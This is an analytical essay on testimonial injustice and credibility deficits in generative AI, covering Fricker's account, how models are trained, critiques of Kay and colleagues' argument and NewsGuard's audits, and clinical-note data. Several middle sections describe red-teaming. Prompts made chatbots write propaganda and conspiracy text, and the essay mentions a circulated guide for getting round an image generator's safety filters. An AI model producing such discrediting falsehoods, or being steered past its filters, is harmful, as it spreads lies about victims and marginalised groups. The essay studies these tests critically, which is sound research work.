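# Testimonial injustice and credibility deficits in the outputs of generative AI

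## What testimonial injustice is, and how generative models learn

Testimonial injustice is the wrong of giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are. A doctor commits it by taking a woman's account of her pain less seriously than a man's because she is a woman. Most later work starts from the account that the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) gave in *Testimonial Injustice*, the opening chapter of a book on power and knowledge. Since 2024, philosophers and AI researchers have applied this account to generative AI, meaning programs such as chatbots and image generators that produce new text or pictures after training on enormous collections of existing ones. Those collections include many examples of people disbelieving others for bad reasons. Whether the programs learn to do the same depends partly on what exactly the wrong consists in and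 partly on how the training works.

### Fricker's account

In the basic case, a speaker tells a hearer something, and the hearer makes a credibility judgement about how much to trust it, usually quickly and without reflection. Fricker thinks the hearer has an obvious duty to match the credibility they give to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. If they give less than the evidence warrants, the speaker suffers a credibility deficit, and if they give more, the speaker receives a credibility excess.

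Many credibility deficits are not injustices. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a new acquaintance online, finds his name under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. He is in fact a fellow ethicist with a post in a medical department. When he attacks a theory in her specialism, she gives his opinion less weight than she would if she knew he was an ethicist. On Fricker's view, he has suffered a credibility deficit but no injustice, even if the web search was hopelessly careless. For a deficit to be an injustice, it must have an ethically bad cause, which Fricker identifies as prejudice. In the central case, this is identity prejudice, a judgement, resistant to counterevidence, about people as members of a social group. Fricker therefore calls the central case "identity-prejudicial credibility deficit".

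Her main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, Tom Robinson, a young Black man, stands trial for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer shows that whoever beat Mayella led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been useless since a boyhood machinery accident. The evidence warrants believing him, but the all-white jury convicts him, and he dies at the prison fence before any appeal can go ahead.

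It matters to Fricker's reading that the jurors sincerely believe Robinson is guilty, rather than convicting a man they privately think innocent. Prejudice has already shaped how they perceive him as a speaker. She holds more generally that a shared stereotype can influence people who don't consciously accept it. Prejudice usually lowers a speaker's credibility somewhat, not enough to make a hearer reject a plainly believable statement, but sometimes enough to make the hearer doubt a true statement they would otherwise have believed.

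Racial prejudice also follows Robinson outside court, at work and in the street. Fricker calls this kind of prejudice a tracker prejudice, and the testimonial injustices it causes systematic. She contrasts these with incidental testimonial injustices, such as when journal referees reject papers because they dogmatically dislike a certain research method. Fricker counts writing as testimony, which matters for chatbots, so the rejected authors do suffer testimonial injustice. It may wreck their careers, but it doesn't expose them to legal or political injustice as well.

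Testimonial injustice can cause practical harm, such as a wrongful conviction. Fricker thinks the act itself is also harmful, because it insults a person as someone who knows things. She describes this as a kind of objectification, in which the hearer stops treating the speaker as an informant and treats them as a mere source of information. McGlynn (2019) criticises that description in *Epistemic Objectification as the Primary Harm of Testimonial Injustice*, and the debate continues. The practical harms are easier to agree on and to look for in generative AI.

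A credibility deficit is *w* − *c*, where *w* is the credibility the evidence warrants and *c* is the credibility the hearer gives. Nobody has a good way to measure *w*, and Fricker doubts that there is any precise science of it. An experimenter can avoid measuring *w* by attributing the same statement, with the same support, to two speakers who differ only in social identity. If *c* differs between them, at least one has received the wrong amount of credibility. Fricker allows that hearers can properly use some stereotypes as rules of thumb, so this inference holds only if the speakers' identity is not itself good evidence on the matter. The comparison also doesn't show whether one speaker has a deficit or the other an excess.

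That last ambiguity matters because Fricker doesn't think excess and deficit are equally unjust. She thinks being believed too readily is usually an advantage. She makes one exception, for a member of a ruling elite whom many years of constant deference have made closed-minded. Luzzi (2023), in *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices*, lists several philosophers who think an excess can wrong a speaker in other cases too, for instance when others press a person to speak for their whole social group. Luzzi's own example is Kelly, a Black lawyer with an upper-class English accent. A colleague's racial prejudice lowers Kelly's credibility and the same colleague's class prejudice raises it by an equal amount, so Kelly ends up with exactly the credibility the evidence warrants. Luzzi argues that this is still testimonial injustice, because treatment based on two offsetting prejudices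 isn't fair.

One objection is that Kelly is no worse off. Luzzi replies that stealing someone's passwords and offering them for sale is unjust even if nobody buys them. That seems right about the colleague's conduct, though it stretches the term well past its usual meaning. The more useful, practical lesson is that varying race and class separately will reveal both prejudices, which a test of only the final verdict on Kelly will miss.

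### Lying or mistaken

A hearer may disbelieve a speaker because they think the speaker is lying, which is a judgement of sincerity, or because they think the speaker is honest but in no position to know, which is a judgement of competence. In *Testimonial Injustice and Trust*, Altanian and Baghramian (2023) follow Fricker in describing identity prejudice as an attack on a speaker's sincerity, competence, or both.

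Robinson's jurors mostly doubt his sincerity; his lawyer begs them to drop the assumption that all Black people lie. Fricker's other main example comes from Anthony Minghella's screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, in which Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father tells her that "there's female intuition, and then there are facts". He thinks a distressed woman's hunch can't amount to knowledge but, unlike the jurors, he doesn't doubt the speaker's sincerity.

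Medicine supplies cases of the second kind. *Medical misogyny* (O'Donovan, Devaney and colleagues, 2026), a study of failings in British women's healthcare, describes a patient called Kathy whose heavy periods left her too faint to stand. Four medical professionals suggested that she had anxiety, and by her account her own doctor attributed the symptoms to her imagination. After nine months she pushed for an ultrasound scan, which found fibroids that needed surgery. She also had anaemia. Nobody seems to have thought Kathy was lying, so a researcher who asked those doctors only whether she was telling the truth would have found no problem. Likewise, a study of chatbots has to ask about both kinds of doubt to detect both.

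### Missing concepts, and an older literature

Fricker distinguishes testimonial injustice from hermeneutical injustice, the wrong of lacking shared concepts with which to understand or express one's experience. In such cases, even a fair hearer may fail to understand the speaker. Her standard example is Carmita Wood, who left a job in Cornell University's nuclear physics department because of what people would now call sexual harassment. When Wood claimed unemployment benefit, no option on the form fitted, so she could only give personal reasons. Fricker thinks Wood was unable to make proper sense of what had happened to her. Berenstain disputes this in *White Feminist Gaslighting*. In transcripts of her hearing, Wood called the man a "dirty old man" and said he treated women as inferior beings. Before leaving, she had also complained to his superior, who dismissed the complaint. On that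 evidence, Wood understood her situation well enough, and her case looks more like testimonial injustice. The two wrongs often occur together, but they call for different evidence, because a hearer who disbelieves a clear report has still understood it, which is not true when a concept is missing.

Berenstain's larger complaint is that Fricker wrote as though the subject were new. Black women in the United States had long been analysing both sexual coercion at work and people's refusal to listen to them. O'Donovan and colleagues point to the writer Anna Julia Cooper and to Sojourner Truth, the abolitionist, who spoke in 1867 about society denying Black women credibility as knowers. *Resisting Epistemic Oppression* cites a 2017 caution from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins against saying that Fricker "coined" or "first theorized" these ideas, because that treats them as valuable only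 once academics notice them. It also grants that Fricker packaged the ideas helpfully for academic philosophy, which seems fair. Berenstain also objects that Fricker treats gender on its own, when racism, poverty and immigration status strongly affect which women are most exposed to harassment. Similarly, a test that varies only gender, or only race, can miss what happens to people who face both prejudices at once.

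### How developers make a chatbot or an image generator

Fricker developed her terms to describe people. Readers need to know roughly how developers build a generative model to see where a credibility deficit might enter it.

Developers begin by collecting data. Programs called crawlers download billions of web pages, and developers add books, encyclopedias, computer code and licensed material. For an image generator, they need pictures paired with words, typically the caption or the description in the web page's code. The collection holds whatever people happened to publish, in roughly the proportions they published it, so it is not a fair sample of the world's speakers.

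Developers then filter the raw web text, using software to remove spam, duplicates and navigation menus, often along with pornography and abuse. Some filters use lists of banned words. Others use a small program that scores each page by how closely it resembles writing the developers consider good. Each of these rules helps determine whose writing the model is trained on.

Most of the learning happens in the next stage, pretraining. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over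 trillions of tokens.

Suppose that in a set of medical notes, "the patient" is followed by "reports" 90 times in 100 and by "claims" 10 times for one group of patients, while for a second, equally large group the split is 70 to 30. A model that ignored the difference and gave "claims" a 20 per cent chance for everybody would receive an average penalty of about 0.50, using natural logarithms. A model that reproduced each group's own rate would receive about 0.47, so training favours learning the difference. The penalty does not depend on whether any of these patients was in pain. Fricker's hearer has to match credibility to evidence, but pretraining only matches predictions to text, so if prejudice shaped the notes, the best prediction includes the prejudice. The same training data probably also contains discussions of *To Kill a Mockingbird* and much other writing that condemns what the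 jury did, and the model learns from that as well.

Image generators also learn by prediction. In the common method, called diffusion, software adds random noise to a captioned picture and trains the model to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. If most pictures captioned "doctor" show men, a model that turns noise into pictures of men when given that caption will do well in training. Some newer systems generate pictures token by token, much as a chatbot generates text.

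A freshly pretrained language model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with five more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations with good answers, and then human raters, or another model working from written rules, pick the better of two answers. Further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers also use this stage to make the model refuse dangerous requests and avoid slurs and stereotypes. They may train image generators further on pictures that raters liked, and some companies use software to rewrite the user's request before it reaches the image model. The raters and rule-writers have their own ideas about which people and claims deserve caution, so post-training can remove a credibility deficit or introduce one.

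The last stage is generation, which begins when someone types a request. The model's weights normally stay fixed during this stage. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Many chatbots can also search the web, and the pages they retrieve become part of the text that the model continues. A diffusion image generator starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the request. Because of the random draw, two people can ask the same question and get different answers. A single shocking reply is therefore very weak evidence of how often a model produces such replies, and a serious test has to repeat each question many times.

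### Hearer, speaker and rival source

A trained model can occupy three roles in Fricker's account. It is the hearer when a user reports something and the answer depends on how much weight the report gets. For example, a woman describes chest pain and asks whether to go to hospital, or a manager pastes in an employee's complaint and asks whether it sounds credible. This role fits Fricker's definition most closely, since there is a report, a response to it and a level of credibility that the evidence warrants. A deficit would show up as different advice on the same report, depending on who seems to be making it.

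A model is in the speaker's role when it describes people to someone else, for example by summarising a witness statement or drawing "a scientist". Often nobody is testifying to the model, so Fricker's definition doesn't strictly apply. But human hearers rely on stereotypes when they judge credibility, and a chatbot with millions of users can supply many of them. Jackie Kay, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shakir Mohamed call it "amplified testimonial injustice" when a model produces and magnifies such views. The stereotypes needn't be vicious. Fricker remarks that almost cosy ideas can nourish hateful ones, and her example is Miss Maudie, a kindly neighbour in Lee's novel, who attributes three-quarters of the rumours about a local recluse to Black people's gossip. She says this in passing, and it seems natural in the town that convicts Tom Robinson.

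A model acts as a rival source when somebody believes it instead of a person. Suppose a patient gives one account of her symptoms, a chatbot's summary gives another, and the doctor goes with the summary. The doctor, a human hearer, gives the machine a credibility excess and the patient a deficit. Fricker holds that credibility is not generally scarce, so giving one source plenty need not leave less for others. But she also calls Robinson's trial a zero-sum contest between his word and a white girl's, and a flat contradiction between patient and chatbot is similar, because the doctor cannot believe both. For this to be testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, identity prejudice must make the doctor quicker to side with the machine against some patients than against others. A doctor who trusts the chatbot over every patient alike is making a serious mistake, but it is closer to that of the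 ethicist with the careless web search.

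## The claim that generative AI repeats testimonial injustice, and the objections to it

Testimonial injustice is one kind of epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as knowers. Before 2024, most philosophers writing about epistemic injustice and algorithms had in mind programs that classify people. A standard example was COMPAS, which predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) turned to programs that write and draw, whose outputs can themselves pass for testimony.

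Kay and colleagues open with the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, which did not involve AI. After the city began taking its water from a polluted river, residents reported discoloured tap water that smelled of sewage. Officials kept dismissing the complaints, and the country took notice only when academic researchers found alarming levels of lead. Kay and colleagues think generative AI can help to discredit people in the same way, and at a much larger scale.

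### The argument in steps

The argument is spread over several pages of their paper, but it comes to five steps:

1. Developers train models on huge collections of material, much of it from the web. These contain prejudiced accounts of some groups, and far more writing by culturally dominant groups than by marginalised ones.
2. The models reproduce both the prejudice and the imbalance.
3. The models have a massive audience, so a prejudiced account travels further than it otherwise would, and is hard to retract afterwards.
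4. Readers take the output to be objective and authoritative.
5. Readers therefore trust the system over the people it discredits, and those people suffer a credibility deficit.

Kay and colleagues add that the process feeds on itself, with dominant accounts growing louder and marginalised ones quieter.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about data and software, and step 3 is hard to dispute now that more than a billion people use AI. Steps 4 and 5 are claims about human psychology, and the conclusion depends on them. As Kay and colleagues say, ordinary testimonial injustice requires only that a hearer give a speaker too little credibility, whereas the algorithmic kind also requires people to give the algorithm too much. If readers discounted a chatbot's remarks as heavily as an anonymous forum post, the first three steps could all be true and still give the conclusion little support. The nearest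 thing to evidence in the paper is a survey experiment that found AI-written propaganda about as persuasive as professional propaganda. That is worrying, but people can be persuaded by a text without believing it over a particular person.

The argument is also mostly about the model as a speaker and a rival source, with little about the model as a hearer, the role that best fits Fricker's definition.

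Kay and colleagues distinguish four kinds of injustice. Two are hermeneutical and arise when a model lacks the concepts to make sense of a group's experience, or gives some groups worse access to information than others. The other two are testimonial. In amplified testimonial injustice, the discrediting starts in the training data and the model reproduces it without anyone intending this. In manipulative testimonial injustice, a person deliberately steers the model into producing something that discredits a group.

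Kay and colleagues' main example of manipulation is Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's version of an OpenAI image generator. Users of the message board 4chan circulated a guide to getting round its safety filters to make white supremacist memes. Researchers at the investigative journalism group Bellingcat used the same method and obtained antisemitic, Islamophobic and racist propaganda. Kay and colleagues also include false accusations of fakery. A candidate for the US Congress in Missouri asserted that the video of police murdering George Floyd was a deepfake (a fabricated recording). This is perhaps the paper's closest case to Fricker's, because somebody refuses to believe a real record of a real event in order to discredit a movement against racism. However, no model produced anything in this case, and the candidate only used the technology's existence as an excuse.

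### What the NewsGuard tests measured

The main evidence for amplified testimonial injustice comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false stories. In January 2023, Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi prompted ChatGPT, which then ran on the model GPT-3.5, to write something advancing each of 100 stories from this catalogue (*The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader*, 2023). It did so for 80 of them, though some took as many as five tries. Two months later, Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster gave the same prompts to GPT-4, which wrote text advancing all 100 stories (*Despite OpenAI's Promises, the Company's New AI Tool Produces Misinformation More Frequently*, 2023).

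Kay and colleagues pick out two of the stories. The first is about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Eyewitness accounts, leaked documents and satellite images show that the Chinese government has detained them in large numbers, but ChatGPT wrote that China had set up "vocational education and training centers" to deal with extremism. Kay and colleagues call this a clear instance of a model perpetuating "state-sponsored testimonial injustice". The second is about the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. ChatGPT wrote that the grieving families were "crisis actors" whom the government was using to push gun control.

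Brewster and colleagues specified the speaker in both prompts, and in the Uyghur case they also specified the conclusion. They asked for a paragraph from the point of view of the Chinese Communist Party arguing that the allegations about the camps were overblown, and for another from the perspective of Alex Jones, the broadcaster who had spread the Parkland story. An actor who plays the prosecutor in *To Kill a Mockingbird* does not thereby give Tom Robinson less credibility than he deserves, and it is hard to see why a model that writes a part on request does so.

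ChatGPT's compliance also didn't depend on whom the story discredited. Brewster and colleagues asked for a CNN-style report about border agents on horseback whipping migrants. Photographs and videos of the incident showed no whips, but ChatGPT wrote the report anyway and attributed parts of it to eyewitnesses, falsely accusing American law enforcement officers. GPT-4's results weaken the argument further, because it complied with every request and so its results can't show any difference between groups. GPT-3.5 refused 20 requests, so its results could have shown one. Its best-known refusal was to write that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, a smear against a Black president, and although one refusal proves nothing, it doesn't support the argument.

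Other details of the scoring made the models look worse than a reader might assume. Arvanitis and colleagues counted a response as misinformation if it contained the falsehood, even if the chatbot then debunked it. They report that GPT-4 added disclaimers to only 23 responses, compared with 51 for GPT-3.5. But at least one prompt, about the Sandy Hook school shooting, told the model to leave out evidence against the conspiracy theory. GPT-3.5 added a debunking paragraph anyway, and GPT-4 did not. GPT-4 may have added fewer disclaimers partly because it follows instructions better.

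Under Kay and colleagues' own definitions, Brewster and colleagues' tests count as manipulation. Brewster and colleagues said they wanted to show what bad actors could do with the tool, not what an ordinary user would come across. Kay and colleagues concede that the study was a "simulation of misinformation" and not an authentic case of injustice, but they maintain that it shows that models memorise testimonial injustices and could amplify them.

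That weaker claim seems right. GPT-4's article on Sandy Hook named a victim's father and a specific rifle, neither of which was in the prompt, so GPT-4 had evidently learned much of the conspiracy theory. This supports step 1 and shows that a model can do what step 2 describes. But step 2 requires the model to do it without being asked, which this example doesn't show.

The Parkland case also doesn't obviously involve identity prejudice. Kay and colleagues say conspiracy theorists attacked the parents for supporting gun control, which is hostility to one side of a political dispute. The Uyghur case fits better, but a government has a strong motive to deny its own abuses whoever the victims are, so prejudice is probably not the whole explanation.

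### The later audits

NewsGuard has since made its tests more informative by asking about each false claim in three ways, as its *AI False Claims Monitor* describes. An "innocent" prompt asks neutrally about the claim, a "leading" prompt assumes that it is true and requests details, and a "malign actor" prompt is written to generate misinformation. *Mistral Repeats State-Sponsored Disinformation Half the Time When Prompted* gives results from 2026 for Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral. In French, Le Chat repeated the falsehood in response to 1 in 10 innocent prompts, 7 in 10 leading prompts and 9 in 10 malign actor prompts. The overall figure of 57 per cent therefore depends mostly on how many prompts of each type NewsGuard included.

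Some observers have complained that the leading and malign prompts exist to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug", because real users have agendas and real propagandists use chatbots. That is a good reason to use those prompts to test how easily people can misuse the tools, but only the innocent prompts show how a model treats the credibility of Uyghurs when the user does not steer it.

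NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero, largely because they could now search the web. Among the questions they answered, the share with falsehoods rose from about 26 per cent to 35 per cent, a much smaller increase than the headline suggests. If every response was a repetition, a debunking or a non-answer, the chatbots also debunked more of the claims, 65 per cent in 2025 compared with 51 per cent in 2024.

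The chatbots also varied widely in how often they repeated false claims. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude repeated 10 per cent of them in August 2025, Google's Gemini 17 per cent, and Perplexity nearly half, although Perplexity had debunked every false claim in 2024. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate across 11 chatbots at a little over 28 per cent in January 2026.

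A more recent test left out the malign prompts. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the question. The chatbots failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results, although the AI summaries above those results failed more often. This comparison matters for step 5 because a reader who gives up chatbots will presumably go back to a search engine, not to the eyewitnesses.

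NPR also describes evidence that fits Kay and colleagues' argument better than the tests they used. In a study published in *Nature*, researchers asked models about China's government and leaders in Chinese and in English. The answers in Chinese were more positive, apparently because the government controls so much of what is published in Chinese, and the same pattern appeared for other countries with little media freedom. The researchers did not have to ask for propaganda to get this result, so a Chinese-speaking reader who asks a neutral question might get an account that favours the state over the people who accuse it. Neither that study nor any of NewsGuard's audits varied who was speaking, so they did not test whether models also treat those people's own reports as less believable.

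### The proposed remedies

Kay and colleagues propose remedies for most stages of a model's life cycle. They want developers to involve affected groups in collecting data, let those groups keep control of it, take the rules for post-training from a representative sample of the public, and document models better. Against deliberate misuse, they suggest automated fact-checking and watermarks, which mark content as machine-made. They acknowledge that a watermark doesn't show whether content is true, and that any program that assigns credibility automatically may itself produce testimonial injustice.

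Their most useful proposal is an audit in which researchers ask members of an at-risk group which stories commonly discredit them, write prompts from those stories, and have members of the same group judge the model's output. Researchers could also count how often the stories appear in the training data. This improves on NewsGuard's catalogue, which tracks misinformation in general. But it could fail in the same way as the 2023 tests, because a prompt that asks for a discrediting story mainly measures whether the model follows instructions. The audit would need neutral prompts to show whether the model tends to produce such stories without being asked.

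### Whether a model can be prejudiced

Even if an audit of this kind found that a model gives one group less credibility, that might not be testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. She requires prejudice, and on her account a prejudice resists counterevidence because the person has some emotional investment in it. Mayella Ewell's neighbours have a strong investment in believing her over Robinson, but it isn't clear that a language model has any such investment.

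One reply is that the prejudice needn't be the model's own. A clerk might reject applicants by following a handbook that a bigot wrote. The clerk may have no feelings about the applicants, but prejudice still explains why some of them fail. Kay and colleagues' description of a model as an "unwitting perpetrator" suggests something similar, with millions of writers in place of the one bigot. However, some deficits may not come from anyone's prejudice. A model might discount a group's reports because its training data held very little about that group, or because of a safety rule that somebody wrote with good intentions.

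Another reply defines prejudice by its resistance to counterevidence and drops the requirement of emotion. Researchers can test for this resistance by giving a model a report from a member of some group, adding stronger and stronger evidence that the report is true, and checking whether the model's estimate of its truth rises to the level it gives for other speakers. If the gap closes quickly, the model was using group membership as weak evidence. If the gap remains despite overwhelming evidence, the model is doing what Fricker's prejudiced hearer does, whatever its internal states. For practical purposes, this seems close enough to prejudice to be called prejudice.

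A more radical reply is that Fricker's condition is too narrow even for humans. Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2012 that institutions can commit epistemic injustice even when no individual is prejudiced. In one of her examples, hearers reasonably treat signs of a good education as signs of credibility, so a society that denies some groups good schools lowers their credibility even if every hearer is fair-minded. Luzzi mentions others who loosen the condition. James Bohman thinks domination explains testimonial injustice better than identity prejudice does, and Steers-McCrum thinks improperly speaking for others is testimonial injustice whether or not prejudice is the reason. Steers-McCrum's idea applies fairly directly to chatbots, which will readily write in the voice of a refugee or a disabled person without consulting one.

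An account of testimonial injustice that doesn't require prejudice needs another way to separate injustices from mere mistakes, like the ethicist's careless web search. Anderson appeals to unjust institutions and Bohman to domination. For generative AI, the analogous claim would be that the deficits fall mainly on groups already at a disadvantage, and that companies produce them through decisions they could have made differently. That is a plausible account of an injustice, and it places responsibility on people who can do something about it. But it is a different claim from Fricker's and needs different evidence.

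Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, tries to organise such claims. He lists seven main classes of epistemic injustice, including testimonial injustice, exclusion from a shared inquiry, control over another person's evidence, and the devaluing of intellectual work such as the data labelling that AI companies outsource to poorer countries. An instance of testimonial injustice can occur between individuals or whole groups, and can be a one-off or part of the structure of society. Mollema adopts a related distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Wanderer, who separates the mistreatment of a speaker in a particular exchange from injustice in the institutions through which people pool information.

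Mollema denies that AI systems have intentions, but he counts them as "quasi-knowers" because they process information in order to produce knowledge. They can therefore contribute to an injustice without being bigoted. In one of his examples, taken from the philosopher Martin Miragoli, an automated system handles asylum applications. An applicant supplies exactly the information that ought to secure asylum, and the system rejects them. No prejudiced official has heard the testimony, but the applicant has still been denied what it entitled them to.

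The taxonomy helps with classification but doesn't solve the prejudice problem. Mollema still distinguishes testimonial injustice from the other six classes by saying that the speaker gets too little credibility "due to a prejudice". He also argues that AI systems build up a surplus of credibility and thereby create a deficit among ordinary users, especially non-Western ones, because chatbots repeat their mostly Western training data without proper references and state falsehoods as facts. These are good reasons to trust chatbots less, but they don't show that people trust them too much, or that those who do trust anyone else less as a result.

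### Hummel's demand for evidence

Hummel's *Privilege Under Review* (2026) is the most direct challenge to the whole line of argument. He writes about AI in healthcare, and most of his examples are systems that score or predict, but his reasoning also applies to generative AI. He agrees that bias is common in medicine and that AI could well make it worse, but he argues that people who allege epistemic injustice tend to assume what they need to show. Showing a tendency to discount someone's testimony isn't enough. They must also show that the discounting gives the speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves, and that it is caused by prejudice, or by whatever their account of epistemic injustice puts in its place.

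Many clinicians show automation bias, a fairly well-studied readiness to accept what a computer recommends over other evidence. Hummel argues that this bias alone doesn't show injustice, since a clinician may defer to the software whoever the patient is. On this view, automation bias is weaker evidence than it first seems that trusting the system leads clinicians to distrust the patient.

He borrows a subtler point from the philosopher David Coady. Societies can treat a group unjustly by denying it education. If its members are then mistaken about some question, giving them little credibility on that question fits the evidence, even though their ignorance has an unjust cause. Coady prefers to judge credibility proposition by proposition. A patient who had no chance to study pharmacology may be wrong about how a drug works and still be the best authority on how much her back hurts. A test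 of credibility therefore has to specify what the speaker is reporting, because no one deserves the same credibility on every subject.

Hummel adopts the philosopher Morten Byskov's condition that a person must have relevant knowledge before anyone can discriminate against them as a knower. Airline passengers care very much about how the pilot flies the plane, but leaving them out of the decision is not unjust, because they lack the relevant knowledge. By the same reasoning, if a validated AI system really does predict addiction better than patients and doctors can, preferring its prediction on that narrow question may not be unjust. Hummel thinks the usual worry about giving machines unearned authority applies to people as well, since we can also trust a clinician's judgement more than its record supports.

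Hummel does accept one case, that of NarxCare, a program widely used in the United States to score patients' risk of misusing opioids. One study compared a component of its score with a standard screening questionnaire and found that the patients it wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. Another author found inflated scores for marginalised patients. Since clinicians in effect have to use such systems, Hummel concludes that the systems discredit people whose own knowledge is more reliable than the score, and that this is epistemic injustice.

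The NarxCare example is weaker than Hummel makes it sound. The inaccuracy shows that patients get less credibility than they deserve, but he offers no evidence that prejudice is the reason. He attributes the injustice to "issues with relative accuracy", a cause without prejudice that he wouldn't accept from anybody else. He may be relying on an account like Anderson's, which he mentions and which doesn't require prejudice, but then he holds NarxCare to a lower standard than automation bias. It seems more consistent to say that NarxCare clearly meets his demand for a credibility deficit, and that whether prejudice causes the deficit is still open.

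Hummel also argues that even a proven epistemic injustice might be worth tolerating if avoiding it would be worse for patients in some other way, because medical ethics has to weigh benefit, harm and autonomy too. This argument matters less here because it applies to most injustices and concerns what to do about a credibility deficit, not whether there is one.

Hummel himself raises the objection that demanding evidence of testimonial injustice can repeat the injustice. People who have always struggled to be believed must now prove that they are not believed, to a standard that others set. Part of what defines fibromyalgia, for example, is that patients are in pain while the established tests find nothing. If only those tests count as evidence, the patients cannot prove their case. Mistreatment may also deprive a group of the means to gather evidence of it. Hummel answers that researchers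 should also count what patients say about their own lives as evidence, but that nobody can do without evidence altogether.

In Flint, the residents were right long before anyone had measured the lead, and officials who demanded proof while dismissing their complaints were part of the injustice. But the measurements ended the argument. The fair response was to test the water promptly, without either believing every report or waiting for residents to produce laboratory evidence. By the same reasoning, complaints about chatbots would be good reasons to run an experiment.

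### What an experiment has to show

Hummel's demands, together with Fricker's definition, imply three requirements for any study that claims to have found testimonial injustice in a model.

To tell a credibility deficit from an excess, a researcher has to know how much credibility a report deserves. One way is to design a task that settles this in advance, such as an experiment with urns of coloured balls, where the proper weight of a report can be calculated. Another is to use old cases where the truth eventually came out, as when a scan found Kathy's fibroids. NewsGuard's tests meet this requirement reasonably well because the stories they use are provably false.

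The speaker's identity has to be the only thing that varies. This is difficult because a change of name can suggest a different age or class as well as a different race, and a change of dialect can alter the meaning of a sentence. The 2023 tests do not meet this requirement. They would have needed pairs of requests with equally strong evidence and a different ethnic group in each, such as two neutral questions about detainees' accounts of two camps.

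Finally, the claim needs evidence about the cause. Even when a speaker's identity has no legitimate bearing on whether a report is true, a difference in credibility could come from prejudice in the training data, a shortage of data about the group, or something developers did in post-training. Researchers can start to separate these causes by comparing a model before and after post-training, or by retraining a small model on altered data. A study that can't do this may still have found unequal treatment, which harms the people who receive it and which many would call discrimination. But developers need to know the cause to correct the deficit, because removing prejudiced text from the training data won't help if the deficit comes from a safety rule.

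## How credibility deficits enter the training data

Training data can carry a credibility deficit in several ways. Some writers record that they disbelieved someone. Journalists quote some people and ignore others, and many communities publish very little on the web in their own language or dialect. Developers then filter out some of what remains. Researchers have measured each of these to some extent, though often in text that only roughly resembles the data used to train modern chatbots.

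### Disbelief in writing

The best measurement of written disbelief comes from hospitals. In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million notes on 1.5 million patients of one large health system in the eastern United States. About 12,000 clinicians wrote the notes between 2016 and 2023.

Beach and colleagues start from Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice and count doubts about patients' sincerity and competence separately. For sincerity, they looked for "claims", "insists" and "adamant", and for accusations of drug-seeking, malingering or "secondary gain" (profiting from being ill). For competence, they looked for phrases like "poor historian", medical jargon for a patient who describes their symptoms poorly. They counted "good historian" and similar phrases as support for a patient's credibility. Doctors have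 no stock phrase for praising a patient's honesty, so the study does not measure such praise.

A plain word search would have produced many errors. Writing in a note that a patient "insists he has stopped drinking" expresses doubt, whereas writing that he "insists on being seen by a cardiologist" only makes him sound demanding. Reviewers therefore labelled 2,337 excerpts by hand, and Beach and colleagues used the labelled excerpts to train a small language model, which was 92 per cent accurate.

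The table gives odds ratios relative to White patients. The figure of 1.29, for instance, means that the odds of a note containing an undermining phrase were 29 per cent higher for Black patients. The ratios adjust for age, gender, insurance, use of an interpreter, diagnoses of addiction or severe mental illness, type of clinician and hospital department.

| Patients | Any undermining phrase | Doubt about sincerity | Doubt about competence | Support for credibility |
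|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Hispanic | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Asian | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

Black patients did worse on every measure, and the gap was widest for competence. Clinicians doubted Hispanic patients' honesty less often than White patients' but their competence more often, and the overall figure of 0.99 hides both differences. Beach and colleagues suspect that language barriers explain some of the doubts about competence. Clinicians doubted Asian patients less often and praised them more. Beach and colleagues suggest that this praise may reflect low expectations, with clinicians writing "good historian" when a patient who seems foreign communicates better than they expected.

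Before adjustment, 0.65 per cent of notes about Black patients and 0.42 per cent of notes about White patients contained a doubt about the patient's sincerity. Most of that gap disappears after adjustment, but most of the gap in doubts about competence remains. How much to adjust is debatable, because if prejudice makes doctors quicker to diagnose a Black patient with a drug problem, adjusting for that diagnosis hides some of the prejudice.

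In one exception to the pattern, clinicians accused Black patients of drug-seeking less often than they did other patients, after adjustment. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians know this stereotype and avoid its language. If so, people can drop expressions they recognise as prejudiced and still use "poor historian", which sounds neutral.

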